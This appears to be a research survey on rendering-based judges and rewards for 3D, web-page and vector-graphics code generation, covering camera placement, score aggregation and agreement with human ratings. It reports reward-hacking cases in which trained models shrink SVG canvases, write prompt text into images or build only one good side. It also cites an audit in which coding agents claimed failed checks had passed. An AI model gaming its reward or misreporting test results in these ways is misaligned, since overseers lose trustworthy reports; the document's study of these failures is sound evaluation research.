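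Most of the rise in the 3D appearance score probably came from scripts that stopped failing. The benchmark gives a missing object a similarity of zero. Yu and colleagues also report some scores for successful objects alone. Comparing these with the overall scores implies that only about 54 percent of the scripts produced an object at the harness and supervised stages, and that those objects already averaged about 0.83 on SigLIP2.

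The failures also make the early Betti errors hard to interpret. The benchmark's rule for missing objects specifies their similarity and Chamfer distance but not their Betti error. If the median excludes missing objects, the starting model's 0.869 may cover only the objects it built, which were probably the easier ones.

The last two rows can be compared more fairly, because they use the same trained weights and failures were evidently rare in both. When the model writes its program in a single pass, without seeing a render, its median Betti error is 0.851, the lowest of any stage. When it renders and revises, the error rises to 0.971, even though appearance and Chamfer distance improve.

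This experiment could also test directly for blind spots. The agent sees one view of the target, while the benchmark scores four. If training on single views taught the model to neglect the rest of the object, the gain should be larger for the view it was given than for the others. The published score averages all four views, so it can't show whether this happened.

### What revision does to the code

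The web-page and drawing tests show the same pattern. TreeBLEU measures how many of the nested structures in a page's code, such as a list inside a menu, also occur in the original page. Drawing cleanliness is the share of a figure's geometric elements that are basic shapes or connectors, which people can edit easily, rather than free-form outlines. With revisions, the trained model's pages and drawings looked more like their targets, but TreeBLEU fell from 0.437 to 0.353 and cleanliness from 0.790 to 0.701.

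The harness lowered both TreeBLEU and cleanliness even before any training. On this evidence, reinforcement learning did little further harm, since each measure fell by only 0.017 compared with the supervised stage, which also used the harness. Most of the damage seems to come from correcting a program by looking at its picture. After each render, the agent is instructed to fix the largest visible difference, and the quickest fix may be to patch one spot, regardless of the effect on the rest of the code. This explanation is a guess, and comparing the code before and after each revision could test it.

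Some measures of structure improved with revision. On a test of turning pictures into editable graphics, the share of formulas that stayed editable rose from 0.893 to 0.937. TreeBLEU is also a limited measure of quality, because it rewards likeness to one particular page, and a developer could sensibly organise the same page in another way. Missing output is again a problem when measuring cleanliness, because 35 percent of the starting model's drawings and 51 percent of the supervised model's failed to render.

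### Adding depth to the reward

To find out which parts of the reward matter, Yu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with four different rewards, starting from the same supervised model each time.

| Reward | SigLIP2 similarity | Mean Betti error |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.871 | 28.27 |
| DINOv3 | 0.866 | 10.56 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.879 | 12.93 |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 and depth | 0.882 | 7.03 |

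Adding depth cut the mean Betti error by 46 percent and barely changed appearance. Depth plausibly helps because it separates parts that overlap in the picture. If this result holds up, a view-based reward can improve hidden structure without extra cameras.

These errors are means, so they aren't comparable with the medians reported earlier. Yu and colleagues also note that the geometry figures in this comparison use their own definitions, so the means may not be divided by the target's counts. Between the harness and supervised stages, the two statistics moved in opposite directions: the median Betti error rose from 0.881 to 1.000, while the mean over successful objects fell from 647 to 13.

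A few extreme objects can largely determine the mean. With 100 objects, a drop of 590 in one object's error would account for the whole improvement from depth. A plant made of hundreds of loose leaves could produce a drop that large. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 lowered the mean by more than depth did, from 28.27 to 10.56, without adding explicit information about geometry.

The results on other tasks raise a further doubt, because the version trained with depth also did better on web pages and drawings, where the reward contains no depth term. For example, its average pixel error on web pages fell from 32.3 to 24.2. Either the benefit spread from the 3D tasks through the shared weights, or the runs differed for another reason. On a video test, the version with depth also wrote three to four times as much output as the versions trained on DINOv2 or DINOv3 alone. Reporting medians and repeating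 the training several times with each reward would resolve much of this uncertainty.

The depth term is also a weak check on masked geometry. Both depths are estimated from coloured pictures, so slats painted on a flat board could fool the depth network as well as the judge. The surface-normal reward in *Nabla-R2D3* has an advantage here because it uses the object's true normals.

### Shortcuts in drawings and page layouts

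Writing code gives a policy new ways to influence the picture that the judge receives. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes a model that wrote drawings in SVG, a format that lists shapes as text. The model set the canvas size in its own file, which determined the size of the render, and it learned to make the canvas extremely small. Rendering every drawing at the size of the reference picture fixed this. When the task was to draw from a text prompt, the model learned to write the prompt into the picture, so the researchers removed such text before scoring.

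Other shortcuts don't show in the picture. During the training described in *RefineSVG* (2026), the model tended to stack redundant shapes that made the code longer without improving the drawing. The remedy was an extra reward for compact code. A judge that sees only the picture can't supply that reward, because a shape hidden behind another changes no pixels.

A similarity score can also be high despite plainly visible errors. *Visual-ERM* (2026) gives the example of a chart that scored above 0.99 on DINO similarity despite mistakes in its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. Extra camera views wouldn't help here because a chart is flat. This matters for CodingDINO because its reward is based mostly or entirely on similar DINO features.

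Web pages have something like other sides, because people open them on screens of different widths. In *Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten models turned 213 designs into web pages. GPT-5's pages looked most like the designs, but only 1.7 percent of their layout values used relative units, which let a page adapt to the screen. Llama 4 Scout's pages looked much less like the designs, but 4.7 percent of their layout values used relative units. In a separate comparison of methods, a simple converter had the lowest pixel error, but it used no relative units and had an absolute-positioning ratio of 58 percent. Its pages could closely match a screenshot at one width and still break on a phone.

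Training a model on visual comparisons doesn't always lead to layouts that rely on absolute positioning. *UI2Code^N* (2025) reports a check for this shortcut in a model trained this way, and the results suggest that the shortcut did not explain the model's gains. A developer can easily add views by rendering the page at several widths.

### Pages that look finished

It is hard to tell from a picture whether a button works. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 coding agents on building complete applications from design pictures and written requirements. People had marked where each button, field or link belonged and what it should do. A test program then looked for each control in the running application and tried it.

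For web applications, the 14 agents averaged 0.642 for placing controls and 0.543 for making them work, and 13 scored lower on behaviour than on placement. The two scores give partial credit differently, so the change in ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on placement and tenth on behaviour. In an audit of 12 of the agents, 90.1 percent of the web applications contained at least one control that didn't respond. These faults resemble defects in a 3D object that are visible only from angles that weren't rendered, because anyone who clicked the control would notice the problem, but a screenshot doesn't show it.

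In *WebUIProof*, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on either a screenshot score or a fuller reward that also included interaction tests. An agent then tried out the finished pages. The table shows the resulting accuracy, with half credit for partly working features.

| Model and task | Supervised training only | Screenshot reward | Reward with interaction tests |
|---|---|---|---|
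| Qwen 2.5 14B, general pages | 26.1% | 38.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 3D simulations | 32.4% | 36.5% | 37.4% |
| MiMo 7B, general pages | 23.8% | 27.1% | 33.4% |
| MiMo 7B, 3D simulations | 17.2% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

The screenshot reward made pages work better in all four cases, so it didn't teach these models to sacrifice behaviour for looks. Part of the reason is that a page must build before it can look good or work. For Qwen on general pages, the share that failed to build fell from 56.3 to 41.4 percent. The fuller reward did better still, but it included both interaction tests and a check for common coding mistakes, so the interaction tests may not explain the whole difference. Tsai and colleagues add that rewarding interaction tests alone tends to produce minimal pages that work, which is a reason to keep the screenshots too.

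### When a second look is harder to get

A web page, like a stored 3D object, is still available after scoring, but a tester has to reach each of its states by clicking and typing. Ten independent on/off controls allow 1,024 combinations, and some faults appear only after a particular sequence of actions.

When Tsai and colleagues let their testing agent take 15 steps per task instead of 5, its agreement with human verdicts rose from 80.0 to 86.7 percent. A judge that can click also needs a good rule for what counts as success. Guo and colleagues first counted a link as working if the page's address changed, which agreed with people only 50 percent of the time. Checking whether the content changed raised agreement to 88 percent.

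Logs and reports are weaker evidence because the agent may write them itself. Guo and colleagues found that 8.3 percent of the development records they audited contained a failed check followed by a claim that it had passed. In one case, a script for checking a job board stopped because a tool was missing, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded. This resembles the example from Lang and colleagues in which an assistant hides error messages from a log, but the audit doesn't show that training rewarded the false reports.

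A judge can often evaluate software without relying on the agent's account of it. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent with a verifier that builds, runs and inspects the finished application and ignores what the agent says about it. The verifier gives zero to an application that fails to build or display, and scores the rest on a weighted checklist of their requirements. On 40 composite tasks, the trained agent scored 72.8, compared with 64.8 for the model it started from. No version was trained on screenshots alone, so the result doesn't show how much the inspection contributed.

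This approach requires a finished product that the judge can run. If an agent's task is to send emails or change records in a live system, repeating its actions may do harm, and the system may have changed since. The judge can then use only what someone arranged in advance to record.

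## How many cameras are needed, where should they stand, and how should their scores be combined?

Software can render a stored 3D object from any direction, so the designers of a judge can choose how many cameras to use and where to put them. The number they need depends on how wide a range of directions each fault is visible from. A tear across the flat underside of a seat is visible from almost anywhere below it, but for a mug slightly less deep than it is wide, a distant camera shows the centre of the floor only if it is within about 30 degrees of straight overhead.

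### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault is visible only from cameras within an angle a of one direction. These cameras form a round cap on the sphere of all possible directions, and the cap's share of the sphere is:

p = (1 − cos a) / 2

If software picks k camera directions independently and uniformly at random, the chance that none of the views shows the fault is (1 − p)^k. For the mug's floor, a is 30 degrees and p is 0.067. Six random views miss a crack there 66 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of catching it requires 44 views. Narnhofer and colleagues score only two views per object, and two random views would miss the crack 87 percent of the time even if the cameras could stand anywhere.

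The table compares random cameras with six fixed cameras at the front, back, left, right, top and bottom. For the fixed cameras, the fault is assumed to be equally likely to face in any direction.

| Fault visible within | Share of directions | Missed by six random views | Missed by six axis views | Random views for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.7% | 90% | 90% | 175 |
| 30° | 6.7% | 66% | 60% | 44 |
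| 45° | 14.6% | 39% | 12% | 19 |
| 60° | 25% | 18% | 0% | 11 |

The axis cameras do better than random ones because random cameras often land close together and show the same thing twice. Axis cameras are weakest in the eight directions that point towards the corners of a cube, each 54.7 degrees from the nearest camera. They catch every fault that stays visible more than 54.7 degrees away from the direction it faces, but they miss a fault that faces a corner if it is visible only over a smaller angle.

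Catching every fault that is visible only within 30 degrees of a single direction takes about 20 fixed cameras. Each camera covers 6.7 percent of the directions, so 15 would be enough if their areas didn't overlap, but circular areas can't cover a sphere without overlapping.

These figures assume that cameras can stand anywhere around the object. The cameras in *Nabla-R2D3* stay within 20 degrees of the horizontal, so none comes within 30 degrees of the vertical, and no number of draws would show the mug's floor. If the software draws the elevation uniformly between −90 and +90 degrees, the cameras cluster near the poles, and one in six comes within 30 degrees of straight overhead. Drawing the sine of the elevation uniformly spreads the cameras evenly over the sphere and reduces that share to one in fifteen.

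The formula also assumes that the judge notices every fault in view. If the judge notices the crack in only half the views that show it, a 95 percent chance of detection requires 88 random views instead of 44.

### Catching a fault once and discouraging it over training

Someone inspecting a single object before using it needs to find the faults in that object. The task is easier in training, because a given kind of fault only needs to lower the generator's reward often enough over thousands of objects.

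Cui and colleagues train for 150 steps with six pictures of each of eight objects per prompt, which requires at least 7,200 pictures. If the software chose new random camera directions throughout training, about 480 pictures would come from within 30 degrees of straight overhead, and about as many from within 30 degrees of any other direction. Six fixed cameras on the axes would supply 1,200 pictures from directly overhead but none from within 30 degrees of a corner direction. New random cameras therefore give some weight in training to every visible region, including those a fixed set never shows.

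The weight may still be too small. If the judge's scores are averaged over views, a fault that lowers the score of each picture showing it by d lowers the expected average by only p × d. If a crack in the mug's floor lowers each such score by 0.3, the expected average falls by 0.02. A generator would still score higher by neglecting the floor if the effort saved raised the average by more than 0.02, much as it neglected the back in the front-and-back example when the judge rarely looked there.

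One compromise is to keep the six axis cameras and rotate the whole set at random for each prompt. The cameras stay well spread out, so they catch a 30-degree fault 40 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for six cameras placed independently at random, and no direction stays hidden throughout training. The size of the benefit is unknown without a training study that compares fixed and random cameras.

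### More views or better views

More views don't always make a judge more accurate. Rank2Score, one of the two reward models in *OuroReward*, uses the six axis cameras by default. *Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment* (2025), which introduced Rank2Score, found that accuracy improved as views were added, then declined as their number kept growing. The paper suggests that the extra views add redundancy and noise. If so, the decline comes from how the network merges views, since an extra view can't remove information from the others.

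Tasks other than judging also show that camera placement can matter more than number. *CDSeg* (2026) transfers object labels from pictures to a 3D scene. On one desk scene, the overlap between predicted and true labels stayed near 93 percent as the number of views fell from 206 to 10, provided that the remaining cameras still covered the objects. It dropped to 89.5 percent with two views and 74.5 percent with one. Using 123 views gave slightly worse results than using 103, so which cameras remained also made a difference. However, labelling tolerates small errors better than fault-finding does, because missing a small crack barely changes the overlap.

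*ACT-R* (2025) plans a camera path that reveals an object's hidden parts before reconstructing it from a single picture. After a test with only six frames, the paper concludes that view quality matters more than quantity.

The largest gain comes from *ViCam3D* (2026), which finds the 3D scan of a scene that matches a written description. With the same number of views, cameras placed according to the scene's geometry reached a combined retrieval score of 83.4, compared with 55.8 for evenly spaced cameras and 54.3 for random ones. Much of this gain is probably specific to indoor scenes, where a badly placed camera may show little but a wall. When the subject is a single object, a camera pointed at its centre from outside nearly always shows something useful.

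For a single object, software can choose cameras that together cover the whole visible surface. *Human-in-the-Loop Atlas-Based 3D Asset Segmentation for Interactive Content Workflows* (2026) describes a method that casts rays between surface points and candidate cameras, as *GAP3D* does, but can select more than one view. It picks the camera that shows the most points, removes those points from consideration, and repeats until at least one chosen camera shows each point.

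This greedy method doesn't always find the smallest possible set, but Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least 63 percent of the best coverage possible with the same number of cameras.

This method helps a judge because its cameras adapt to the object. If a generator makes a chair with a deep recess, the method adds a camera that looks into it. But it guarantees only lines of sight, and the judge may not make out much detail at a shallow angle. A stricter version could count a point as seen only when a camera views it from within, say, 60 degrees of the surface normal.

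### Searching for the worst view

A judge could concentrate on where an object looks worst instead of covering its whole surface equally. Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Worse The Better*, tried this with point clouds, objects stored as coloured dots. Several existing programs predict how people would rate a damaged point cloud, usually from six pictures, each taken from the centre of one face of a cube around the object. Su and colleagues placed nine candidate cameras on each face and used a ranking network to find the one with the worst-looking picture.

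The ranking network trains without human ratings, using pairs of pictures that show the same cloud from the same camera with different amounts of damage. It learns to tell which picture has more. To choose a camera, however, the network must compare pictures taken from different places, and it could treat an unflattering angle as damage. A check with 15 people suggests that this isn't a serious problem. The network's choice matched the people's most common choice in 78 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing.

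Su and colleagues then ranked the nine pictures for each face from best-looking to worst-looking and gave the rating programs only the pictures of one rank at a time. One program, PQA-Net, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.67 on the best-looking pictures and 0.77 on the worst-looking ones. The other three programs also did best with the worst-looking pictures, although their accuracy didn't rise with each step down in rank. This is probably because the best-looking pictures hide damage that people notice when they look at the whole object.

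Su and colleagues trained a second network to propose the camera directly from the point cloud, to avoid rendering every candidate. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for two of the five rating programs they tested.

| Program and dataset | Random cameras | Cube-face cameras | Proposed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQA-Net, SJTU-PCQA | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.821 |
| PQA-Net, LS-PCQA | 0.331 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
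| MM-PCQA, SJTU-PCQA | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| MM-PCQA, LS-PCQA | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.621 |

The proposed cameras beat both baselines on this measure for all five programs on all three datasets. Gains were smaller on LS-PCQA, which has 31 types of damage. Searching more candidates added little. For PQA-Net on SJTU-PCQA, going from 9 to 49 candidates per face raised the correlation only from 0.772 to 0.784.

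This study used the scores only for assessment, not to train a generator. In training, searching for the worst view would make it harder to miss faults that lie between the cameras. It would also penalize objects for views that look bad for good reasons. For example, an electric guitar seen from its edge is a thin strip, and a generator might learn to thicken it.

### Testing far from the training cameras

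A held-out camera a few degrees from a training camera shows nearly the same picture, so it is a weak test. In *3DGSI-Assessor*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose held-out cameras far from the training cameras for a dataset of pictures rendered from Gaussian splats. They set aside some of the photographs of ten real scenes and fitted splats to the rest with six methods that also compress the result. Different compression settings gave 760 versions of the scenes, and rendering each version from 20 cameras produced 15,200 pictures.

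Ten of the cameras for each scene come from the photographs used for fitting. Xing and colleagues grouped those photographs by position and viewing direction into ten clusters, then took the camera nearest the centre of each. The other ten come from the photographs they had set aside, and are the ones with the highest value of:

S = 0.25 × (D + L + E + Θ)

D is the camera's distance from the training cameras. L is higher where few training cameras are nearby. E is 1 if the camera is outside the region that the training cameras enclose, and 0 otherwise. Θ measures how much the camera's viewing direction differs from those of the training cameras.

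Θ measures a candidate camera's novelty by the largest angle between it and any training camera. This works poorly when the training cameras surround a scene, because almost every candidate points in roughly the opposite direction to one of them. Θ is then large even if another training camera points in exactly the same direction as the candidate. The smallest angle would be a better measure of novelty.

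People rated each picture beside the real photograph taken from the same position. Pictures from the training cameras got higher ratings for overall quality, geometry and colour. The gap was modest. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the large number of training photographs and expect a much bigger gap when there are few.

This is some evidence that optimising a 3D model for one set of cameras makes it look worse from others. It is indirect, because the software fitted each scene separately and no generator learned from the ratings. Xing and colleagues also argue that their views are a harder test than random held-out views, but they don't compare the two. Applying the same idea to a generator trained with the six axis cameras would put the test cameras in the eight corner directions.

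### Learning which views to use

A program can also learn which views are useful. In *Look Where You Can*, Bali, Guru and colleagues (2026) trained a view selector for reconstructing mechanical parts that stand on a floor, against a wall or in a corner, so that some cameras are blocked. Each part has 36 candidate cameras, at 12 azimuths and three elevations (0, 30 and 60 degrees). The selector picks one to five of them, and a language model with about 2 billion parameters turns the pictures into a program that builds the part.

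The reward is the volume shared by the resulting solid and the true one, divided by the volume they fill together. For each part, the selector tries four sets of views, and group relative policy optimization makes the sets with the highest reward more likely. Meanwhile, the language model learns to write the correct program from the best of the four sets. Bali and colleagues then freeze the selector and train the language model by reinforcement learning too.

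To measure the value of the views apart from this joint training, they also gave one fixed language model views chosen by different rules. The table shows the average overlap, in percent, on about 4,000 test parts.

| Number of views | Random | Evenly spaced | Greedy coverage | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
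| 4 | 38.8 | 42.7 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Greedy coverage accounts for most of the improvement over random views, partly because it avoids cameras with blocked views, which the random and evenly spaced rules sometimes pick. With five views, its lead over even spacing shrinks to 2.2 points. The learned rule scores 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than greedy coverage. This gap grows when a separate language model is trained on each rule's views. With five views and reinforcement learning, the learned rule reached 61.8 percent and greedy coverage 55.4 percent.

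Two learned views cover 54 percent of the surface on average, compared with 76 percent for greedy coverage. The selector places the two cameras close together rather than on opposite sides, which helps determine the depth of one important feature. With three or more cameras, it tends to choose the front, side and top views of an engineering drawing. Bali and colleagues traced part of the benefit to side views of a part, which show how far the designer extruded a flat outline. When they removed the information from those views inside the language model, its predictions of extrusion depth in particular became less certain.

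A program can infer much of a mechanical part's hidden side from the visible one, because the part's shape follows from a few numbers. A judge can't infer whether the hidden side of a generated chair has a hole in it, so judges can't make do with less coverage in the same way. With five views, the learned selector still leaves 28 percent of the surface unseen, and a judge would miss any fault there.

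This study included training, but the selector chose the generator's input, and the reward came from comparing solids. The selector was trained to raise the same reward as the generator. If a selector for a judge's cameras were trained that way, it would learn to pick flattering views. It would need to be rewarded for finding faults instead, with some independent check that the faults are real.

### Mean, maximum and minimum

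After the judge scores each view, a rule must combine the scores into one number. Suppose one object scores 0.9 from one camera and 0.3 from the other five, while another scores 0.8 from all six. The second object ranks higher by the mean (0.8 to 0.4) and the minimum (0.8 to 0.3), but the first ranks higher by the maximum (0.9 to 0.8).

If the combined score is the maximum across views, a generator can score well by making only one good side. If the judge in the front-and-back example saw both sides every time and took the maximum, training would still optimize only one of them. Adding cameras makes this worse, because another camera can raise the maximum but never lower it.

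The rules also differ in how much they penalise small faults. Suppose a fault is visible within 30 degrees of one direction, and an object is scored from six fresh random cameras by a judge that makes no errors. If the fault lowers a picture's score by d and all the other pictures score the same, it lowers the expected mean by 0.067 × d and the expected minimum by 0.34 × d. The minimum falls about five times as much because a single camera that shows the fault is enough to set it. The maximum is practically unaffected.

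Real judges make errors, and these affect the minimum score more than the mean. *RMTL* (2026) trains a robot with a reward from a model that compares pictures with a written goal. The reward is the mean score from six fixed cameras, because the gripper may hide a cube from one camera and a close-up may leave out the wider scene. In one example, the six scores for the same instant differ substantially. Over whole episodes, the mean is smoother than the score from any single camera. It can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all six scores share.

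A simple calculation shows when each rule is best. Suppose a sound object should score 0.8 in each of six views, and the judge's score for each view has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the chance that each rule ranks the sound object above a faulty one.

| Faulty object | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view deserves 0.6, the others 0.8 | 72% | 81% | 54% |
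| All six views deserve 0.7 | 96% | 87% | 87% |

The minimum is best at catching a fault in one view, while the mean is best when the whole object is slightly worse. With errors twice as large, the minimum loses most of its advantage on the single fault (62 percent against 61 for the mean). Adding cameras also creates more chances for a bad error. With 20 cameras and the original error size, a sound object that should score 0.8 in every view would get a minimum of about 0.61 on average.

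Averaging the two or three lowest scores, instead of using only the minimum, reduces the effect of one bad error. The judge could also render the lowest-scoring area again from slightly different angles and keep the low score only if the new pictures confirm it.

### When some views deserve a lower score

The best argument for taking the maximum score is that some views of a good object show little of what the prompt asks for. *Are We Ready for RL in Text-to-3D Generation?* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum for two of the rewards in training AR3D-R1, a text-to-3D generator. One of the paper's illustrated prompts describes a motorcycle with a yellow headlight. A picture from behind can't show the headlight, so a judge that compares each picture with the prompt may give that view a low score even if the motorcycle is perfect.

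If a judge scores front views higher than correct back views, the mean and the minimum both reward the wrong change. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to a picture of the front and 0.5 to a correct picture of the back. A correct object has a mean of 0.65 and a minimum of 0.5. If the generator puts a second front on the back, which is known as the Janus problem, both rise to 0.8. The error therefore raises the minimum by 0.3, twice as much as the 0.15 it adds to the mean. The maximum is 0.8 for both objects, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the second front.

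Taking the minimum score across views works well if low scores mean damage, but badly if the judge simply prefers some sides to others. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMCS*, attribute repeated faces and incomplete geometry to the 2D bias of picture-based preference models. The minimum penalises an unfinished back but rewards a second face. Taking the maximum instead removes that reward, but it tolerates the unfinished back.

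Besides telling the judge which side each picture shows, designers can give it all the pictures together.

### Judging the views together in AR3D-R1

AR3D-R1 makes an object in two steps. It first writes a short plan of the overall shape and builds a coarse mesh, then writes about the details and builds a refined one. Training uses group relative policy optimization with eight attempts per prompt. Four kinds of reward come from different judges:

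- HPS, the human-preference score for pictures, grades six evenly spread views separately, and the highest score counts.
- UnifiedReward, a model that grades pictures, also scores the six views separately, and again the highest counts. For the refined mesh, it adds up grades for fit with the prompt, logical coherence and style before taking the maximum, so all three come from the same picture.
- Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, looks at all six views together. It checks whether the coarse mesh belongs to the right category, and grades the refined mesh for smooth colour, coherent materials and plausible texture.
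- ShapeLLM, a language model that reads 3D points, checks the refined mesh for each part that the prompt mentions. It reports whether the part exists and how complete it is, including whether the number is right.

Tang and colleagues tested several combinations on Toys4K, a collection of about 4,000 objects. Before reinforcement learning, the generator had a CLIP score of 22.7 and a kernel distance of 0.249. Kernel distance, like FID, compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better.

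| Rewards for the coarse mesh | Rewards for the refined mesh | CLIP score | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both maxima | 25.0 | 0.235 |
| None | Both maxima, joint check | 25.7 | 0.223 |
| Both maxima | Both maxima, joint check | 27.8 | 0.194 |
| Both maxima, joint check | Both maxima, joint check | 28.3 | 0.182 |
| Both maxima | Both maxima, joint check, part check | 28.6 | 0.178 |
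| Both maxima, joint check | Both maxima, joint check, part check | 29.3 | 0.156 |

Rewarding the coarse mesh as well as the refined one produced the largest single gain, 2.1 points of CLIP score. Adding a joint check raised the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the part check raised it by 0.8 to 1.0. These smaller gains are uncertain because a separate comparison of training strategies lists 28.7 for the two-step method instead of 29.3, a difference as large as the gain from a joint check.

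The ablation can't show whether the maximum was a better choice than the mean or the minimum, because every version uses the maximum. Both measures of success also rely on pictures, so they would probably miss objects with only one good side, which is the fault the maximum is most likely to allow. If the CLIP score averages over many views, it would penalise a poor back somewhat, but mainly for not fitting the prompt.

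The way the rewards add up may give the maximum a lot of influence. Tang and colleagues divide each reward by the number of grades it contains, but UnifiedReward still ranges from 1 to 5, while the others range from 0 to 1. A one-point improvement in UnifiedReward's score for its best view can therefore outweigh a complete failure of the joint check, though each reward's actual influence depends on how much it varies among the eight attempts.

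The joint check uses the same six pictures, so it adds no coverage, but it should help by catching faults between views. Its questions matter as much as its access to all the views. A horse with two heads could still pass as a horse and have smooth colour and plausible texture. The part check could catch the extra head, but only if the prompt mentions heads.

The best rule for combining scores probably depends on the quality being judged. The maximum works for checking whether a motorcycle has a headlight, because one good view is enough to show it. An average of the lowest few scores would be safer for checking whether the surface has holes, because a hole may be visible in only a few views. Checking whether the object has too many headlights requires looking at all the views together. AR3D-R1 includes the grade for logical coherence in the same maximum as the grade for fit with the prompt,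 so an object gets full marks for coherence if it is coherent from its best side.

Researchers could compare these rules without much extra computation, because all of them can use the same per-view scores. They could train one copy of a generator on each rule with the same prompts, starting noise and cameras, then count faults in views from held-out cameras. They should count unfinished sides and repeated fronts separately, since a rule that reduces one may increase the other.

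## Which quality scores agree with people, and what do the people see?

Counting faults by hand is too slow for everyday use, so most researchers rely on automatic quality scores. To validate a score, they ask people to compare or rate finished objects, then check how often the score matches their judgments. For some qualities, the best scores now match people's judgments in almost nine out of ten comparisons. But people usually watch a video of the object turning, so their judgments depend on projections too.

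### Measuring agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the object with the higher score is also the one people prefer. If ties aren't allowed, guessing gives 50 percent. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that the score and people rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, 75 percent agreement is a τ of 0.5.

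Spearman's ρ compares positions in two rankings of n items:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It is imprecise when there are few items to rank. For eight methods, a measured ρ of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9.

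Ranking methods by their average score is easier than choosing between two objects, because errors on single objects partly cancel out in the average. GRPO requires harder comparisons, between objects that one generator made from the same prompt. Most validation data compares objects from different generators, which tend to differ more in quality. A score could do well on those comparisons and still be a poor guide in training.

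### From CLIPScore to trained judges

CLIPScore uses CLIP to turn a prompt and a picture into two lists of numbers, then grades the picture by the cosine of the angle between them. For a 3D object, researchers average the grades over several views. Duggal, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this score with newer ones in *Eval3D*, using expert judgements of objects that six text-to-3D methods made from 160 prompts. The table gives each score's pairwise agreement with the experts, in percent. GPT-4V is a multimodal language model from 2023, and Eval3D is the team's own set of measures.

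| Quality judged | CLIPScore | ImageReward | GPT-4V | Eval3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the prompt | 74.1 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 88.7 |
| Attractiveness | 62.0 | 75.4 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Coherent structure | 64.0 | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Shape matches colours | 43.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 | 83.0 |

CLIPScore does best on fit with the prompt, which is what it measures. The first three judges agree with the experts less than half the time on whether the shape matches the colours. That may be no worse than guessing, because the experts could also declare a tie.

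Training a judge on people's ratings, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues did with HyperScore, should bring its scores closer to those of the raters, but can leave it reliable only on the kinds of objects they rated. Such a judge therefore needs testing on objects from generators not represented in its training data.

Maiti, Agapito and Kokkinos (2025), in *Gen3DEval*, ran this kind of test on a vision-language judge, a language model that also takes pictures as input. Gen3DEval accepts up to eight pictures at once, so it gets four of each object in a pair, spaced evenly around a full turn, and picks the better object. To judge surface quality, it uses pictures of the surface normals instead of coloured ones. Its training data combined about 5,000 human comparisons with artists' models that the team had damaged on purpose, for example by adding floating fragments or seams.

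Gen3DEval's judgments matched people's 89 percent of the time on appearance, 86 percent on fit with the prompt and 67 percent on surface quality, in a test on new generators and prompts with ambiguous pairs removed. The figures for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, were 69, 55 and 54 percent. Gen3DEval's lead over older scores was small for fit with the prompt, where CLIPScore reached 80 percent and ImageReward 85 percent. A note with these results mentions empty prompts for the older scores, so it is unclear how fair that comparison was.

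On artists' models with artificial surface damage, Gen3DEval picked the undamaged version 99 percent of the time. It evidently detects the damage it was trained on far better than it predicts people's opinions of surfaces from new generators. Maiti and colleagues also describe its results on objects with the Janus problem as "slightly erratic", even though four views at right angles should often show an extra face.

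### Measuring one property at a time

Eval3D renders 120 pictures of each object, all from an elevation of 15 degrees, and computes five measures:

- Geometric consistency compares the object's true surface normals with normals estimated from the coloured pictures. The score is the share of pixels where the two directions differ by less than 23 degrees.
- Semantic consistency follows each corner of the mesh through the pictures that show it, and checks whether its image features stay similar. A corner that looks like part of a nose from one side and part of an ear from another counts against the object.
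- Structural consistency gives one picture to Stable-Zero123, a network that predicts how an object looks from other directions. It then compares the predictions with the real renders.
- Text alignment turns the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a boat, and has a multimodal model answer them from 12 views. The object passes a question if the answers are right for some view and its neighbours.
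- Attractiveness comes from pairwise verdicts by GPT-4o or from the average ImageReward grade.

Separate measures can show problems that don't show up in a single grade. Of the six methods, ProlificDreamer produced objects that fitted their prompts best, but it came last or second to last on all three consistency measures. The method based on Gaussian splats had the worst geometric consistency but the best semantic and structural consistency.

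The structural measure improves least on earlier judges. Its 69.2 percent agreement with people barely beats GPT-4V's 68.9. It also scored MVDream only slightly above DreamFusion, 81.1 to 77.6, although Fei and colleagues, using other prompts, found the Janus problem in none of MVDream's objects and 69 percent of DreamFusion's. Duggal and colleagues suspect that some older methods score well on the geometric measure because they make simple, convex shapes, so a generator trained on this measure might learn to leave out detail.

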